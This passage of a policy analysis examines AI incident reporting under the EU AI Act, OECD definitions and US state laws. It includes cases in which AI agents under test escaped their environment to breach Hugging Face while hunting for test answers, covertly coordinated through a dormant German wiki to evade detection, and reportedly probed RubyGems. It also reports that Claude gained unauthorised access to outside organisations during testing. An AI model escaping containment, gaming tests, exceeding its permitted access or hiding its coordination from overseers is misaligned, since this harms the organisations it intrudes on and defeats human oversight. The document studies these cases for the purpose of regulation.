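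Some filter is reasonable, since otherwise every disputed loan decision could become a serious incident under the AI Act. But lawmakers put "serious" in points (a), (b) and (d) and left it out of (c), and "large scale" appears nowhere in the definition. The Commission's reading is also narrower than the OECD's definition, which requires a violation to be serious but not to affect many people. If police jail one innocent person for months because of a false face match, that is plainly a serious violation of human rights, but it is hard to call it large-scale. The Commission's guidance doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could still read point (c) more broadly.

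### Which AI systems are exempt

Several sectors already had incident reporting, and lawmakers wanted to avoid duplicate reports. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 therefore covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and other incidents are reported under the Medical Device Regulation. The odd result is that a near miss involving an AI diagnostic tool is still reportable under device law, while one involving an AI system that ranks emergency calls is not a serious incident (AI Act).

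The same limit applies to other high-risk uses where an equivalent reporting law exists. The Commission counts AI that helps run digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity among these uses, because NIS2 and a 2022 directive on critical entities cover those sectors. Banks and other financial firms have a similar exemption. If an electricity company's AI system systematically cut power to poorer districts, the incident would be reportable under the Act, but serious damage the system caused to a substation would not be.

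If the final guidance keeps this reading, the two-day limit for infrastructure will rarely apply, because the systems most likely to disrupt a grid are exempt from it. Under NIS2, the infrastructure operator generally files the report, but it may know little about the AI system it bought. The provider could check whether other customers have the same fault, but would have no duty to report the disruption under Article 73.

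Some products fall outside Article 73. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists EU product laws that have their own strong approval systems, including those for aviation, motor vehicles and marine equipment. AI in an aircraft therefore stays under aviation's rules, including for near misses. The self-driving car that Perset and colleagues used to illustrate their tiers would also fall outside Article 73.

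The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, added machinery to this group by moving it to Section B. It also requires the Commission to add matching requirements, including ones that reflect Article 73, to the machinery rules by August 2028. Lifts and toys remain under Article 73, and their makers may have to report the same event twice.

### General-purpose models

Chatbots and AI agents often run on general-purpose models, which are not high-risk systems in themselves. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable of these models, the ones with systemic risk, to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents (AI Act) and possible remedies "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

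Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, and Article 3(49) defines them only for AI systems, not for models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, addresses both gaps. Under Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, signatories send a first report within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms in Article 3(49). They update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

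The five-day category covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including cases where the model copies itself out. It has no equivalent in Article 3(49) or in the OECD's list of harms. As in NIS2, a breach can matter before anyone has traced an injury or a financial loss to it. For the AI systems with the widest reach, the code therefore brought back a cybersecurity concept that the OECD had left out.

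Lawmakers noted in the preamble to the Omnibus that following the code doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an OpenAI security incident of July 2026 was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents.

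### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
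| Article 73 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chapter III, Sections 1–3, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1–3, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union left Article 3(49) and the text and date of Article 73 unchanged, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Section 1 of Chapter III, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply before December 2027. A provider can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, and that it has nothing to report. The amending articles don't resolve this. Systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules start to apply will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for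 public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus does change who receives some reports. Providers will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority if they build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions for systems built on a company's own model include infrastructure, law enforcement, courts and regulated products. Centralising these reports should make it easier to notice when one model causes problems in several countries. Member states were also slow to name national recipients. By late July 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

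The guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025. The Commission released a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. It still had not published a final version in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The draft has blanks where examples should be, and one sentence on when companies must involve outside product assessors breaks off after the word "if". On 4 November 2025, the Commission issued a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

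## How the borrowed concepts have held up in use, 2024 to 2026

### AIM's daily use of the definitions

The OECD applies its definitions in AIM, which it now calls the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. Since November 2024, language models have sorted them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A small model discards what looks irrelevant and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label.

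The label therefore depends partly on how journalists wrote about the event. In the OECD's example, an incident is labelled a hazard if two of the three articles about it read like accounts of a hazard.

AIM can record only events that the press covers. The OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents* that media and academic reports probably cover only a small subset of all incidents. Near misses must be especially rare in the data, since a fault that hurt nobody seldom makes the news. AIM also collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The OECD doesn't check the articles for accuracy. It also gives two figures for AIM's output, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

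Because of these limits, AIM tracks public attention better than it tracks harm. The OECD used it that way in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage.

### What the common reporting framework asks for

The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents to AIM directly. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the form for these reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal of product recalls, and AIM itself. They kept the 10 criteria that at least three sources shared and added 19 others. None of the sources comes from aviation or nuclear safety, although the 2023 stocktaking had surveyed both.

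Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The other 22 cover:

- the date, the country, the system and the organisation behind it;
- the number of deaths, injuries or people affected, and any financial loss;
- who was affected, and which human rights and OECD principles the case concerns;
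- the industry, the business function, any critical infrastructure, and how widely the system was in use;
- whether the incident involved improper use, the training data, the model, or several AI systems interacting;
- the system's licence, task and degree of autonomy;
- any action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, and anything else.

A complete report can leave out when and where the incident happened and which company's system was involved. This makes sense for reports from members of the public, who may not know which model an app uses. Such a report would be a poor basis for an investigation, but the framework lets countries make more of the criteria mandatory.

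For severity, the form offers the OECD's five terms and "other". Like the 2024 definitions, it has no separate option for a near miss.

The OECD form asks about autonomy and interactions between systems, which suits AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) goes further by identifying the evidence investigators need, namely activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and recommending what developers should keep. Somebody could attach logs to an OECD incident report as supporting material, but outsiders rarely have them.

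### Three OpenAI agent cases

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the agents went looking for the answers to the test. The agents ran on two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one.

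Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to Arnold and Llerena, the intrusion caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury. OpenAI notified the AI Office.

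AIM has at least three entries for this breach, and their reasons for calling it an AI incident differ. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes it as an AI incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) treats the security breach itself as the harm, which is the NIS2 test but not one of the OECD's four kinds of harm. Harm to property fits better than either, because the OECD includes financial loss in that category and a company has to spend money to recover from an intrusion.

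The second case came to light in September. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. The agents had used the site for about two months to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

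Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't give its date. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, says OpenAI did not report the case. The first account is somewhat stronger because it names the official who confirmed the filing. Even if it is right, the date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" and the agents had been on the site in the spring.

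AIM again has at least three entries, and the errors are worse. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it began in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) calls a nearly abandoned wiki "critical online infrastructure". The AI Incident Database, where human editors review submissions, lists one incident in its entry on *DSEWiki* and dates it to 24 May 2026. Counting AIM entries would give three incidents in up to three different years.

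The third case concerns RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

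The last two columns of the table are the author's own reading of the definitions.

| Case | Harm shown | Report to the AI Office | OECD terms | AI Act, Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Compromised systems and limited financial loss | Yes | AI incident (harm to property) | Probably not a serious incident |
| German wiki | Unwanted posts, but no measurable loss | Accounts conflict | AI incident if taking over a site harms property; otherwise AI hazard | Not a serious incident |
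| RubyGems | None | No | AI hazard if the researchers are right | Not a serious incident |

The OECD's definitions cover all three cases if the researchers are right about RubyGems, but they work less well for ranking the cases by severity. None clearly qualifies as "serious", although the Hugging Face breach alarmed governments far more than most events that AIM labels as incidents.

### The dispute over the duty to report

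Part of the dispute concerns models that a company has not released. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has said the unreleased model was mainly responsible.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, disagrees, pointing out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider must report serious incidents. MLex (2026) also reports that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear what this means for a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

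The trade association has the better argument on Hugging Face, because it would be strange if a company could avoid reporting what a released model did by running an unreleased one beside it. That argument would not help in a case that involved only unreleased models. The exemption is widest for those models, which outsiders know least about. Arnold and Llerena expect them to be more capable than public models and often to run with fewer safeguards.

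The other disagreement is about whether the Hugging Face breach caused the kind of harm that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the breach arguably falls outside the definition because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch consider the breach reportable.

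OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in full. The code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case fairly well but the wiki case poorly. The Next Web observes that there is "no obvious reporting clock" when a model behaves in a way nobody intended but with no concrete consequence. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly, since it had reported only the most serious case. That inference is much weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki case.

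US state laws have a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research nonprofit GovAI.

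### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Regnier publicly reminded AI companies that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

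OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. Anthropic was involved because its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

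By 6 December 2026 the requests had not led to a formal investigation, and the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. They also said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU, and that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that basis, the Commission could penalise a company without deciding whether the incident itself was reportable.

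### What the OECD and the EU did not borrow

Reporting systems in older fields depend on more than definitions. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They first reviewed the literature on these industries and on AI governance to find the main choices that a designer faces. This gave them seven:

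- whether the aim is learning or accountability;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security;
- how close to harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who learns the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

They then picked reporting systems from each industry and sorted them by these choices. Because they selected the systems deliberately, the comparison can show which designs exist and why, but not how many accidents each one prevents.

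Wei and Heim's most useful finding for the AI Act is that few systems serve both learning and accountability. One system can do both in theory, but people who fear a fine won't report candidly, so they suggest separate systems. Aviation largely separates the two aims, with investigators who are not allowed to assign blame and reports that omit personal details. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

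The EU, by contrast, combines incident reporting and enforcement for general-purpose models. The AI Office, which receives the reports, is part of the Commission, which can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and now faces a possible investigation. It filed no report on RubyGems, and the only known consequence so far is that the AI Office is in contact with it. The cases differ in gravity, so they don't prove that reporting is penalised, but a company's lawyers could easily conclude that it is.

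The OECD's framework gives reporters little protection. One of its seven mandatory criteria is information about the submitter, including their role, affiliation and email address. An engineer who wants to report a fault in their employer's system cannot do so anonymously through the standard form.

Wei and Heim also stress that information is usually scattered among many people. They cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation authority's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. In a hospital study they cite, emergency room staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers reported some that staff had not.

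In the agent cases, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and outside researchers exposed the wiki and RubyGems episodes. Article 55 requires only the provider to report, though the provider may be the last to notice an incident or the slowest to disclose it. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

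Independent investigation is also missing, although OpenAI voluntarily let an outside organisation investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to GovAI's brief, such inquiries have produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. The EU does not require independent investigations or require developers to routinely share what they learn. The brief recommends both, along with rules on which data companies must preserve and a trial of "safe harbours" to protect companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

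### Should reporting wait for harm?

The main arguments for a harm threshold are that too many reports can bury the important ones and that companies need to know when the law requires them to report. It is easier to establish whether someone was hurt than whether someone might have been.

Figures from medicine show how many reports a near-miss rule could produce. An online summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives hospital data in which 82% of safety events caused no injury, 18% a minor injury and fewer than 1% a serious one. It also mentions an estimate of 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. The hospital data imply only four or five harmless events for each harmful one, so the two ratios can't measure the same things. The number of reports evidently depends on how the rule defines a near miss.

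Supporters of earlier reporting say the same figures support their case, because a regulator that hears only about serious injuries misses over 99% of the events it could learn from. Arnold and Llerena add that if a law requires reports only after mass casualties or enormous damage, the government learns little from them that it wouldn't already know. They also object to tests that nobody can apply until the facts are known. For example, an incident report should help to establish whether the Hugging Face agents deceived OpenAI, so it makes little sense to make deception a condition for filing one.

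They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or that expose a failure of safety or security. To limit the burden, they suggest a short initial notice followed by a fuller report, periodic reports for less urgent cases, and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. Only the most serious events would trigger the more demanding requirements.

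The argument from volume is sound, but the argument from legal certainty is weaker. The wiki case shows that harm can be as hard to judge as risk, since lawyers could dispute whether thousands of posts on a dormant site damage anyone's property. It is usually easier to judge whether an agent left its test environment or entered another organisation's systems without permission. A short list of such events, like the one in EU aviation law, would give companies a clear rule that doesn't depend on an injury. It would have covered the Hugging Face case from the first day, without OpenAI having to decide whether the harm was serious.
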